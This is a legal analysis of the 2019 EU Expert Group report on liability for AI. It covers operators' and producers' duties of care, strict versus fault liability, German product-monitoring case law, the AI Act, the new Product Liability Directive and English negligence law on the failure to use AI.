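# Operators' duties of care in the 2019 report of the EU Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies

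## What was the Expert Group asked, and where does its report rely on fault?

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) examines who should pay when artificial intelligence, connected devices, blockchains and similar technologies cause harm. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, made up of sixteen experts, wrote it for the European Commission, which proposes new EU laws. Its 34 findings range from insurance to the legal status of robots. The experts wanted those who run the more dangerous machines to pay for harm even if no one had been careless. For most of the rest, they kept an older rule, under which victims can recover compensation only from someone who failed to take proper care. Findings 16 and 17 set out what proper care should mean for those who run these technologies and for the companies that make them.

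In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for legislation on robots and liability and raised the idea of giving robots legal personality, which the experts later rejected as unnecessary. In March 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group in two formations. One dealt with the Product Liability Directive, the EU's 1985 law on defective goods, and never published an official report. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a later book chapter by Wendehorst, describes it as largely dominated by stakeholders. The other, the New Technologies Formation, published the 2019 report. Its members were mainly academics, including Wendehorst, and they met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. With the help of technical specialists, they examined self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere.

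The Commission asked whether existing liability rules suited these technologies and still gave investors stability and users a reason for trust. If the rules fell short, the experts could recommend changes that went beyond existing national and EU law. But they could address only liability outside contract, not safety rules or technical standards.

The Expert Group's report is not binding. A notice at the front attributes its views only to its authors. Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence: explanations on the Expert Group's report*, an industry association paper, reports that a Commission official, Dirk Staudenmayer, told Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official line. The Commission still used it as one basis for its own report on AI safety and liability in February 2020, as Wendehorst notes.

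### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Tort law decides when one person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. In the EU it remains mostly national law, with common rules for only a few matters, such as defective products and data protection breaches. By default, a loss stays with whoever suffers it unless there is a convincing reason to shift it to someone else, and that reason differs between kinds of liability.

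Suppose a branch falls from a tree and smashes the windscreen of a neighbour's parked car. Under fault liability, the tree's owner pays only if she did something wrong, such as ignoring dead wood for years. Her duty of care is to do what a careful owner would do, which might mean checking the tree every spring and sawing off whatever is rotten. Sometimes a statute defines this duty, but often a court has to decide afterwards what was reasonable in the circumstances. The neighbour must show that she breached the duty and, in probably most European countries, that she did so intentionally or negligently. He carries the burden of proof, so he loses if nobody can establish whether she inspected the tree.

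Under strict liability, a person can be liable however careful she was. If a legislature made owners strictly liable for falling branches, the neighbour would need to show only that the branch came from the owner's tree and broke his windscreen. The owner would be liable even if she had a perfect record of inspections. From the nineteenth century onwards, European legislators introduced rules of this kind for trains, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear power. The usual justification is that the liable person exposes others to a risk that she controls and benefits from. In return, the statutes often cap what she has to pay. Producers of defective goods face a related form of strict liability, under which the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

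### Who counts as an operator

The Expert Group found the traditional categories of owner, user and keeper unhelpful for digital technologies. It chose "operator" instead, meaning the person who controls the risk connected with operating the technology and benefits from its operation. Control is a matter of degree. Someone who only switches a system on has some control, and someone who enters a car's destination or sets a robot's next task has more. As systems become more autonomous, influence over the details of their operation shifts to whoever shapes and updates the algorithms.

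That is why a technology can have two operators. In the report's Illustration 7, the frontend operator is a private individual who owns a self-driving car and decides whether to use it for shopping or a business trip, and how often, when and where. The backend operator is the manufacturer or another company that continuously provides cloud navigation, updates the maps and driving software as the whole fleet learns, and decides when the car needs maintenance. This company also benefits, perhaps from the data the car generates or from a purchase price that reflects years of expected use. One company can fill both roles, as when a fleet operator sells rides in cars that it also runs from the backend. Parliament later adopted the distinction, which Wendehorst says she developed.

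Where there are two operators, the experts would place strict liability on the one with more control over the risk, which will very often be the frontend operator. They did not use benefit to choose between them because it is often very hard to quantify. For cars at the two highest levels of automation, however, they suggested that a legislator could place liability on the provider who runs the system and enters the car in the national registry. They also debated at length whether the producer should simply bear strict liability for operation, since malfunctioning technology would cause most future accidents. Two points against this were that the owner still decides when and where to use the machine, and that owners would end up paying for the producer's insurance through the price.

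All of this concerns strict liability. Finding 16, on duties of care, refers to "operators" without distinguishing between the two kinds. Under its wording, both the car's owner and the company behind the software therefore owe a duty of care, each for what they control.

### Where strict liability stops

The experts thought a technology should fall under strict liability if it may typically cause harm as significant as that from risks already under strict liability, because victims of similar dangers deserve similar treatment. They did not think novelty alone justified strict liability. Significance depends on both how often harm may occur and how severe it may be. Finding 9 gives the example of technologies "operated in non-private environments" that may typically cause significant harm.

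The Expert Group considered strict liability appropriate, for the time being, primarily for things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. It had in mind objects above a certain weight and speed, and it counted delivery and cleaning robots as candidates if they work where others may be at risk. In one of its examples, the sensors of a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory malfunction, and the robot leaves the building and runs into a passer-by on the street. The passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault.

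Smart home appliances will typically not qualify for strict liability. Stationary surgical or industrial robots may not either, because they work in a confined space near a small number of people. Those people usually have other protection, patients through contractual liability and factory staff through workers' compensation schemes. Much software also falls outside strict liability. When the experts wrote, fault-based rules already covered harm from trading algorithms and usually covered harm from autonomous healthcare applications. Strict liability typically covers only physical injury and property damage, so it would rarely cover a purely financial loss. Fault is therefore the ordinary rule for a large share of what people call AI, and the duties of care matter most there.

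Wendehorst opposes strict liability for small robot vacuum cleaners on practical grounds, because they hardly ever cause significant physical harm by themselves. When they do, usually either the machine was defective or somebody deployed it badly, as when a retirement home lets one clean unsupervised where elderly residents might stumble over it. A duty of care can cover the retirement home's mistake. Strict liability would make every business with such a machine take out insurance, and in her view only the insurance industry would gain.

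Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, call the distinction between high and low risk circular, since the experts never specified when harm counts as severe or potentially frequent. Operators would not know in advance which standard applied to them. A doctor using diagnostic software might find out only from a judge, after a patient was harmed. If a legislator removed the doubt by listing the high-risk applications, the definition would become unnecessary. Data on the risks of new systems are also often scarce, and nobody has measured the risks of machines that customers adapt or that keep updating.

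Bertolini and Episcopo also doubt the criteria for strict liability. A smart home application can set fire to a private house and kill guests who never accepted the risk. Trading and diagnostic software can do severe harm even though it does not move. If movement triggers strict liability, companies may prefer fixed robots to mobile ones for no good reason. Bertolini and Episcopo would rather regulate one class of application at a time, as the EU has done with drones.

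The charge of circularity seems right about the wording of finding 9, but less so about the explanation that follows it. The experts placed vehicles and drones under strict liability and surgical robots under fault, so a doctor using a diagnostic program could guess fairly safely that fault applies. It is unclear which rule covers things in between, such as a light delivery robot moving at walking pace. The experts' principle of comparison partly answers the objection about the burning house, because they were asking whether a new device is more dangerous than the conventional things that existing law already leaves to fault, but it does little for the guests.

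In Finding 4, the Expert Group says that the technologies and their risks are too diverse for any single solution. It did not claim to have written a statute, and it wanted legislators to settle the details of which operator should be liable. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament tried to provide the missing certainty by asking the Commission to propose a regulation with an exhaustive list of high-risk systems in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Systems not on the list would stay under fault liability.

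Wendehorst recounts that a first version of the list, from April 2020, met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and that Parliament published the final text with the annex blank. Even with a completed list, an exception in the resolution would have applied strict liability to a system that the Commission had not yet assessed if it caused repeated incidents with serious harm. A later listing would have applied retroactively from the first such incident, so an operator relying on the list could still have been strictly liable for harm from a system not yet on it.

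### Care on both sides of the line

Operators who are strictly liable still owe the duties of care. Finding 6 provides that fault liability and strict liability should continue to coexist, and the Expert Group added that a breach of duty may trigger fault liability whether or not the operator is also strictly liable. For example, if a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying through a forecast storm and one falls and injures a passer-by, the retailer may be strictly liable for the inherent risk of drones and also liable for its fault in failing to ground them.

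A victim may have reason to bring a claim based on fault, even though it is harder to prove, because compensation under strict liability is often capped and may exclude some kinds of loss. The experts also observed that courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so high that fault liability is difficult to tell apart from strict liability.

### Why fault fits these technologies badly

The Expert Group saw no well-established model of how a learning system ought to function, and therefore little against which to measure the conduct of the person running it. By contrast, a court judging the owner of an old tree can draw on general knowledge about trees. A learning system may also change without direct human control, so that nobody chose how it behaved on the day of the accident. Existing duties of care apply to human conduct, and applying them to processes inside a machine would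 require adjustments that themselves need justifying.

Turning to the developer does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer used the best knowledge available at launch, the law permitted the system, and the system later made a harmful choice in a situation nobody had foreseen. The harm may not result from any flaw in the original design. The experts left open whether releasing the system at all, or using it in that setting, would then be careless. Legislators could help by setting minimum rules, but these may take years. Industry standards carry less weight in court until lawmakers recognise them.

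The victim also has to prove both what care the law required and that the defendant did not take it. The experts compared two smoke detectors that fail to sound. Someone can find faulty wiring by opening the device, but finding a firmware fault requires analysing the code and whether it suits the hardware. For a system built with machine learning, even that may not explain the failure. The cost alone may stop a victim from suing. Wendehorst concludes that fault liability is "not an ideal response" to the risks of AI, though she thinks liability for defects may not be wholly satisfactory either, since a defect is hard to identify for the same reasons.

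The Expert Group nevertheless kept fault-based liability for most devices. It thought that specifying further duties of care, or shifting the burden of proving fault, might be enough to resolve the disruption that digital technologies bring to tort law. Under finding 16, operators should choose, monitor and maintain their systems properly. Under finding 17, producers should make that possible and keep monitoring their products after sale.

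## What must an operator do when choosing, monitoring and maintaining a system?

Most of finding 16 applies existing law to new technology. A haulage firm already has to buy a lorry that can carry the load, monitor how its staff drive it and have the brakes checked. The Expert Group wanted operators of digital technologies to owe "an adapted range" of the same duties. It listed choosing, monitoring and maintaining the system, but introduced the list with "including", so a court could add other duties.

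### The three duties

An operator has to choose "the right system for the right task and skills", so the system must suit the job and the operator must be able to handle it. A small clinic would choose badly if it bought an excellent diagnostic program but nobody on its staff could recognise the cases the program handles poorly. The Expert Group accepted that more advanced technologies make it harder for operators to acquire the necessary skills, but it left that risk with operators, while asking producers to help with suitable design, clear descriptions and possibly training.

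The experts explained that operators must organise monitoring so that someone has the job of reading the system's alerts and knows what to do next.

Maintenance covers safety checks and repair, and presumably software updates as well. In one of the report's examples, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and one possible cause for which the retailer would be liable is its failure to install a necessary update.

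The report's executive summary adds a fourth verb, "operate". People who use technology that poses no increased risk should still "properly select, operate, monitor and maintain" it. Illustration 9, in which a retailer flies its drones through a foreseeable storm, shows why the addition is useful. The drones may have been a sensible purchase and in perfect repair, but the retailer was at fault for not interrupting the flights. Careless operation is the more natural description of this fault, although one could also call it a bad choice, since a drone is the wrong system for deliveries in a storm, or bad monitoring, if nobody looked at the forecast. The label should make little difference to the injured passer-by, because the list in finding 16 is open.

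In Illustration 10, an airline buys a plane whose autopilot has a new AI element. In very exceptional circumstances, this software can crash the plane unless the pilot disables it by hand. The airline must familiarise itself with the feature, monitor the plane, and ensure that its pilots receive training and exchange information and experience. An airline that does none of this mainly breaches the duty of monitoring, in the broad sense that includes training. It has also neglected the skills it needs under the duty of choice. The airline can be at fault even though it did not write the software and buying the plane may have been reasonable, because it could have prepared its pilots for the danger. International agreements may limit what it has to pay.

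Finding 16 does not divide these duties between a frontend and a backend operator. The experts' test of who has more control decides only which operator is strictly liable. Suppose the company that runs a self-driving car's software also decides when the car needs servicing. If the company never requests a brake check, an owner who relied on it to do so was probably careful enough. If the car displays a request and the owner ignores it for months, she is at fault. Fault is harder to assign if the company sent a single warning to an app that she rarely opens. A court would have to decide what each could reasonably have done, and might find both at fault.

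### Where a user can go wrong

Later in the report, the Expert Group listed four points at which someone who uses a tool can be at fault. He may be wrong to act at all, wrong to use a tool instead of doing the work himself, wrong in his choice of tool, or wrong in how he uses or monitors it. The retailer in the storm could have gone wrong at each of them. Perhaps it should have cancelled that day's deliveries. If the deliveries were urgent and the roads were safe, it should have sent a person in a van. It might have owned a heavier drone that could cope with the wind and failed to use it, or it might have flown a suitable drone too high.

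A mistake at one of these points makes the user liable only if the user made it intentionally or negligently. A retailer that tests a drone thoroughly and buys it without discovering a hidden flaw has chosen the wrong tool but has not been negligent.

The list is more useful than finding 16 in one respect, because it includes the decision to use a machine at all. An operator could choose the best available system, monitor it closely and service it on time, and still be at fault because the task needed a person. But the list leaves out maintenance, and neglecting it is probably the most familiar way of being careless with a machine. A court would presumably treat neglected repairs as a failure to control the tool properly.

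### How the law sets the standard

These duties do not specify how often an operator must inspect a robot or how many hours of training a pilot needs. If no statute does either, a court has to rely on what the Expert Group called "social beliefs about the prudent and reasonable course of action".

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets part of a standard in advance by listing duties for "deployers" of high-risk AI systems, such as an employer that uses software to sort job applications. The Act's definition of deployers excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A private person with a household robot would therefore owe the duties in finding 16 but not those in Article 26.

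Of the three duties, monitoring has the closest counterpart. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is much like the airline's duty to train its pilots. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

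The AI Act has only a weak counterpart to the duty to choose the right system. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which should keep them from using a system for something its provider never intended. But Article 26 contains no general duty of choice, and an employer does not breach it merely by buying a mediocre recruitment program when a better one was available. The Act covers maintenance indirectly, by requiring the instructions to describe any necessary maintenance, including software updates.

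Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties concerning high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Authorities can enforce Article 26 with fines, but the article does not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation. She needs a claim under another rule, such as national fault liability.

When a court sets the standard of care after an accident, it already knows what happened, and it is usually easy to think of one more precaution that would have prevented it. If judges regularly require that precaution, a careful operator pays damages almost as often as one under strict liability. The experts had seen this happen in many national legal systems. They thought digital technologies often magnified the duties further, despite their added safety features. One likely reason is that a connected machine produces a constant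 stream of data, so its operator could have noticed more.

### When the operator did everything right

Even a demanding duty of care does not cover every malfunction. In Illustration 12, a hospital uses an AI-driven surgical robot and complies with "all possible duties of care". The robot injures a patient when it malfunctions in a way that nobody could have foreseen, so the hospital is not at fault. The patient also cannot count on strict liability, which the experts thought might be inappropriate for stationary surgical robots.

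Cases like this are why Wendehorst has doubts about fault liability. When software reacts unpredictably to a new situation and nobody can explain why, it is hard to trace the harm to anyone's intent or negligence.

The experts proposed a rule modelled on vicarious liability, under which an employer may have to pay for harm done by an employee. Under finding 18, an operator that uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as it would have been for the helper. Otherwise, as Wendehorst also argues, the operator could escape liability by giving the work to a machine. The experts also wanted the law to attribute everything the technology does to its operator, anticipating the objection that a self-learning machine acts on its own and so breaks the causal link between the operator's conduct and the harm.

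How much this helps a victim depends on the country, because finding 18 does not change national rules on vicarious liability. In some countries, an employer is liable for any wrong an employee commits while working under its direction and for its benefit. In Austria, tort law makes the employer liable only if the helper was unfit for the task or the employer knew the helper was dangerous. In Germany, an employer can avoid liability in tort by showing that it selected and supervised the helper with due care.

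The Expert Group's statement that the hospital in Illustration 12 should be liable "in any case" under finding 18 seems too strong. Under the German rule, a hospital that took every care in selecting and supervising a human assistant would not be liable in tort for the assistant's mistake. If the law is to treat the robot the same way, the hospital should not be liable for the robot either. The patient may have a claim under her contract with the hospital, but a visitor injured by the same robot might not.

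Extending vicarious liability also leaves some non-physical harm uncovered. Wendehorst observes that when AI violates fundamental rights, for example by discriminating, the organisation using it is often not at fault. Vicarious liability would help only if a human would have been liable for doing the same thing. A woman rejected by a biased recruitment program might benefit, since anti-discrimination law already applies to human recruiters. But for many other non-physical harms, no such law exists.

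### Judging a machine that is better than a person

In many countries, vicarious liability also requires that the helper did something wrong. A robot cannot be careless, so a court needs another measure of its performance. The Expert Group reached no final conclusion on this, but the answer it found most convincing became finding 19. Under that finding, a court should at first compare the machine with a human helper. Once machines are better than people at preventing harm, the court should compare the machine with similar technology that the operator "could be expected to use". What an operator can be expected to use depends on its duty of choice under finding 16.

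Illustration 13 applies this to the length of a surgical cut. Suppose an operation typically requires a cut of 40 millimetres from a human surgeon, 20 from a good robot and 10 from the best robot on the market. If a hospital's robot makes a cut of 80 millimetres, it has plainly performed badly. A cut of 30 millimetres is harder to judge, because it is better than a surgeon's but worse than a good robot's. The hospital's liability then depends on whether a careful hospital would already have replaced the machine. The experts saw this as the same kind of question as whether the hospital needed better X-ray equipment or more doctors. Hospitals do not have to own the best equipment, so the 10-millimetre robot matters only if this hospital could reasonably have been expected to buy it.

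Once machines outperform people, much of an operator's vicarious liability depends on whether it chose its system well. The rule still helps a patient when the hospital's robot performs worse than robots of its kind normally do, because she does not have to show that the hospital was careless.

Under this comparison, a hospital whose robot makes a 30-millimetre cut may have to pay compensation, while a hospital whose surgeons make 40-millimetre cuts does not, as long as courts compare surgeons only with other surgeons. Yet the experts warned that the law should not discourage the use of machines that are safer than people. The Problem would disappear if a hospital could be careless in relying on human surgeons, but finding 16 applies only to operators, and a hospital without a robot is not operating one. The experts' list of four possible faults includes wrongly using a tool instead of doing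 the work oneself, but not wrongly failing to use one.

### Negligence and the failure to use AI in English law

English lawyers have since considered the reverse case. In the summer of 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement concludes that the existing law of negligence can deal with harm from AI without special legislation. It is guidance and does not change the law, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

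Their account of negligence resembles finding 16. The barrister Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a court will often ask which system the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Lawyers who use AI should investigate a system before relying on it for a client, test whether it suits the task and review what it produces. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that a professional who does not understand a tool well enough may find it hard to argue that she used it with reasonable care. The firm advises doctors who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, why they agreed with the answer and how they applied it to the patient.

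Unlike the Expert Group, the English drafters hold that nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system itself, because it is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the system negligently. Hospitals also owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that they remain responsible for proper care even when they entrust part of it to someone else. Mandagere reports that an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer for a defect in a diagnostic tool. This makes English law on hospitals similar to finding 18. However, the duty may not help the patient in Illustration 12 if it requires only that everyone involved takes reasonable care and nobody was careless.

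The statement goes further than the Expert Group did on the failure to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the statement's examples. A radiologist might be negligent for not using a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor might be negligent for manually checking a business with far too many similar transactions for any person to review. A solicitor might be at fault for not advising a client to consider an AI tool for searching a large volume of documents. The standard of reasonable care changes as a profession adopts new tools, so conduct that met it a few years ago may no longer do so.

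This does not mean that doctors must use AI whenever it is more accurate than they are. Under the usual English test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A radiologist who works without AI is therefore safest from a negligence finding while respected colleagues do the same and can give good reasons for it. Even if she was negligent, the patient has to show that using the system would probably have prevented the harm. Clyde & Co warn that this may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the system would have shown at the time.

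## What must a producer do before and after a product is sold?

Under finding 17, producers should "design, describe and market" their products so that operators can meet the duties in finding 16, and they should adequately monitor the products after sale. Producers have these duties because operators rely on them for information. An airline, for example, can train its pilots only for dangers it knows about, and it depends on the manufacturer to tell it about most of them.

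Operators still bear the risk of lacking the necessary skills, but the Expert Group thought it unfair to leave producers "entirely out of the equation" as technology becomes harder to master.

Suppose a company sells a diagnostic program to a small clinic. The company should design the program to flag scans it cannot read reliably, since otherwise the clinic's staff would have little to monitor. It should state in the manual which patients it tested the program on. If it tested the program only on adults, its sales staff should not recommend it for children, because the clinic might then choose the wrong system through no fault of its own.

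German tort law already required much of this. Brenner's doctoral thesis on product monitoring, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter* (2025), describes separate duties to design a product safely and to instruct its users. Producers must guard against foreseeable misuse, but they do not have to make a small car as safe as a luxury one if buyers can see the difference and adapt to it. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act now place similar duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. They must supply instructions and design the systems so that deployers can interpret the output and people can oversee the operation.

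In Illustration 11, which returns to the airline with the new autopilot software, the aircraft maker is primarily responsible for alerting the airline to the risk of a crash. The maker may also have to offer training courses, and it has to monitor the software once it is on the market. The airline is at fault if the maker explains the danger and the airline never trains its pilots. If the maker doesn't warn the airline, most of the blame shifts to the maker, although the airline still had to familiarise itself with the new feature. Monitoring matters because the maker can compare reports from every airline that flies the plane, while a single airline may see just one odd incident.

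A producer owes these duties "whether or not" it is also an operator. A carmaker that sells a self-driving car and then runs its software from the backend therefore has the duties of both a producer and an operator.

### The gap after the sale

Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. In most member states, it could also rely on the "development risk defence", which applied if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Expert Group observed that these rules suited physical goods that left the producer's control permanently. They did not cover harm from a faulty update installed a year later, and they did not require producers to monitor products after release.

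Brenner explains that producers still had an indirect reason to monitor products they had already sold. A company that ignored reports about last year's model risked selling a defective one this year, and it would be strictly liable for the new units. The directive gave it no such incentive for the units already in people's homes.

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted that cybersecurity weaknesses may appear well after a product enters circulation, and that producers might then argue more often that the defect arose after that point. EU safety law already required producers who learned of a risk to inform the authorities and act. But they owe that duty to the public, and someone the product has injured still needs a basis for claiming compensation.

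Bertolini and Episcopo criticise much of the Expert Group's report but welcome the idea of extending duties of care beyond the sale. They mention sellers and service providers as well as producers, whereas finding 17 covers only producers.

### How German courts developed the monitoring duty

The Expert Group pointed out that many national legal systems already had a duty to monitor products in tort law, and thought this duty would be of "paramount importance" for technologies that depend on a changing digital environment. It did not specify what adequate monitoring involves, but German courts have been working on that question for decades.

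In 1940 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held in a case about brakes that a manufacturer that discovers a danger after the sale must do everything reasonably expected of it to avert the danger. A manufacturer could therefore avoid this duty by never looking for dangers. In March 1981 its successor, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed this problem in two cases about sprays against apple scab, a fungal disease. The fungus had become resistant, so the sprays no longer protected the fruit. The court held that manufacturers must look for unknown harmful properties and dangerous consequences of use, rather than wait to hear of dangers by chance. According to the ruling quoted by Schwenzer in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, they must also keep following scientific and technical progress in their field.

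These old fruit cases are surprisingly similar to a cyberattack because something hostile in the spray's environment had changed, while the spray itself had not.

On 9 December 1986 the court extended the duty to dangers that arise only when a product is combined with another company's product. The case concerned a fatal crash on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another manufacturer's handlebar fairing. A manufacturer may have to watch for such dangers and act against them. A company that makes smart locks, for example, might have to watch the popular apps used to open them, though it could hardly test every app. Brenner notes that it is still largely unsettled how much a producer must have contributed to a danger before it has to deal with it.

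He supports placing the duty on the producer because it knows how it made the product, usually receives accident reports first, and can still warn customers or recall the goods. Monitoring also costs the producer relatively little, because it has to study its old products anyway to make the next ones safe.

A producer must do what is necessary and reasonable. Courts expect more when the possible harm is serious and likely and the precaution is cheap. At a minimum, the producer has to evaluate the information that reaches it, whether in a letter, a social media post or sensor data. It may also have to search for information. Brenner argues that connected products and automated analysis have made this easier, so producers themselves increasingly have to collect safety data from their devices. The extent of this duty varies between products.

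Privacy law complicates such data collection. German rules based on the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally require the user's consent before a company reads information from a connected device, and German data protection authorities interpret the exceptions narrowly. Brenner would allow access without consent where a producer needs it to fulfil its monitoring duty. He compares this to the automatic emergency call in cars, for which European data protection authorities accepted an exception because the system is required by law. The argument is sensible, but a statute regulates the emergency call in detail, whereas a producer would have to judge for itself how much data its monitoring duty justifies.

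### When a warning is enough

Monitoring a product does not by itself prevent accidents, so a producer that fails to monitor but learns of a danger by chance and reacts properly is not liable. It is harder to determine what a proper reaction involves.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this on 16 December 2008, in a case summarised by DGUV (2009), the association of the country's statutory accident insurers. A manufacturer had sold nursing beds with design flaws that could cause fires or trap patients. A care insurance fund, which had supplied the beds to people at home, had them refitted and asked the manufacturer to reimburse it. The fund had no contract with the manufacturer, so it had to rely on tort law.

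The fund lost. The court accepted that the manufacturer had to counter the danger to patients' lives, especially since the flaw lay in the design and not in a few faulty units. But the fund knew about the danger and how to remove it. Social insurance law also required the fund to provide patients with safe beds, and the court assumed that it would do so. Information was therefore enough to protect the patients, and the manufacturer did not have to refit the beds itself.

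A producer may owe more than a warning if users would still be unable to judge the danger and adapt to it, or if there is reason to think that they will ignore the warning and endanger other people. Whether a warning is enough therefore depends partly on the operator. A hospital with its own technicians may need only a clear notice, while the owner of a household robot may not know how to respond to one.

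A producer can also do more with connected products than it could in 2008. Brenner attributes the traditional focus on warnings and recalls to the practical limits of analogue products. When some owners kept using Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones despite a recall over fire risk, Samsung used an update to stop the batteries from charging, which a manufacturer of nursing beds could not have done.

### New malware under findings 14 and 17

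Under finding 14, a producer should be strictly liable for defects that appear after the sale as long as it still controls updates or upgrades. The defect might come from a bad update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. For the lack of a needed update, the producer should be liable only while it has to provide updates. The experts wanted to supplement this rule with fault liability for failures to monitor.

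Suppose a company sells an internet-connected heating controller that only it can update. Two years later, criminals release malware that makes boilers overheat, and the resulting fire destroys the furniture in the flat next door. Under finding 14, the neighbour can argue that the controller lacked a necessary security update. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the malware did not exist when it sold the controller.

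A producer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular cyberattack. The wording of finding 14 rules out the development risk defence altogether, but the explanation excludes it only where it was "predictable that unforeseen developments might occur". New malware seems a clear example, because any maker of connected devices knows that some will appear.

Under finding 17, the neighbour's claim depends on how the company behaved. The company was at fault if customers had reported overheating boilers for a month and nobody there read their messages, but probably not if the malware spread overnight and the company sent out a fix the next morning. In that second case, the claim might also be hard to make under finding 14, since people can hardly expect an update before anyone knows about the attack. But if the malware exploited a weakness that was in the software when it was sold,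 the controller may have been defective from the start.

The fault-based duty becomes more important if the company has stopped providing updates and no longer has to. Finding 14 then offers little help with a danger that is entirely new. But the company may still learn of the attacks, and a careful producer would at least tell owners to disconnect the device. A warning may not be enough if many owners are likely to ignore it and put their neighbours at risk.

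### What EU law now requires

The EU has since adopted much of finding 14 in the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. If a shop sold the heating controller in November 2026 and the attack came in 2028, the 1985 directive would still apply.

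The new directive expressly covers software. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, a court assesses the product's safety up to the moment that control ends. The ability to supply updates counts as control. The manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect was caused by the lack of a safety update within its control. This does not apply if it offered the update and the owner did not install it. Contrary to the experts' advice, the directive keeps the development risk defence, but a manufacturer in control of its product must take account of knowledge that emerges after the sale. Member states may exclude the defence in certain cases.

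Legal scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a monitoring duty. Brenner thinks it does not, because a duty to react with updates does not imply a duty to look for dangers. Others already speak of product monitoring under the directive. For a connected device the difference is probably small, since a company that is liable for failing to provide updates has a strong reason to find out which ones the device needs.

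Other EU laws require monitoring directly. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written monitoring plan. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, which may come from deployers or other sources. The Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules would also delay these duties, until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

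The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, would cover the heating controller. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027 they must also look for and fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Neither this regulation nor Article 72 covers the airliner in Illustration 11, which falls under aviation safety law.

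Neither set of duties has its own rule on compensation, and nor do the AI Act's duties for deployers. Under the new Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm. The directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market. It leaves national fault liability in place. If the fire in the neighbouring flat had spread to a bakery downstairs and destroyed its ovens, the bakery could not claim for them under the directive, but in Germany it could sue the manufacturer for failing to monitor the controller or to warn its owners. The German monitoring duty has no fixed end date, although it weakens over time. It also covers products that the manufacturer cannot update, such as an old machine with no internet connection.

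## Who has to prove that a duty was breached?

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and she believes the retailer that runs it neglected a safety update. As in any ordinary claim based on fault, she has to prove that the retailer was at fault and that the missing update caused the accident. If the robot might just as well have hit her with the update installed, she loses.

If a statute required operators to install updates within a week, the claimant would at least know what to prove. The Expert Group observed that where no rule sets the standard, a claimant also has to persuade the court what care the operator owed. She might need evidence of how quickly other retailers update their robots, and the retailer could reply that a careful business tests an update before installing it.

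The experts kept the ordinary rule that the victim must prove fault but proposed three exceptions, any one of which could shift the burden to the defendant. The exceptions apply if proving fault is disproportionately difficult, if logs are missing, or if the defendant broke a safety rule.

### Disproportionate difficulty

Under finding 27, the victim must first prove that the technology caused the harm. The burden of proving fault should then shift to the operator if "disproportionate difficulties and costs" of establishing the standard of care and proving its breach justify this. The operator would have to show that it took proper care, and it would lose if the court could not tell whether it had. It could still win with good maintenance records and evidence that its practice was reasonable, so the rule does not impose strict liability.

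The experts justified shifting the burden of proof by pointing to the parties' unequal access to the facts. A pedestrian may be unable to find out how an opaque system works or who was supervising it that morning, while the retailer may have records of both.

Courts already have ways of helping victims who cannot find out what happened inside the defendant's business. The experts cite *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. He did not have to prove negligence, because barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless somebody there has been careless. This inference is weaker for a learning system, which may fail even though everyone took care. Finding 27 avoids the problem because it does not require carelessness to be the likely explanation.

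The experts accepted that national courts could often reach similar results with such tools, but they wanted "a clear rule" so that the law would converge across Europe and people could predict how courts would apply it.

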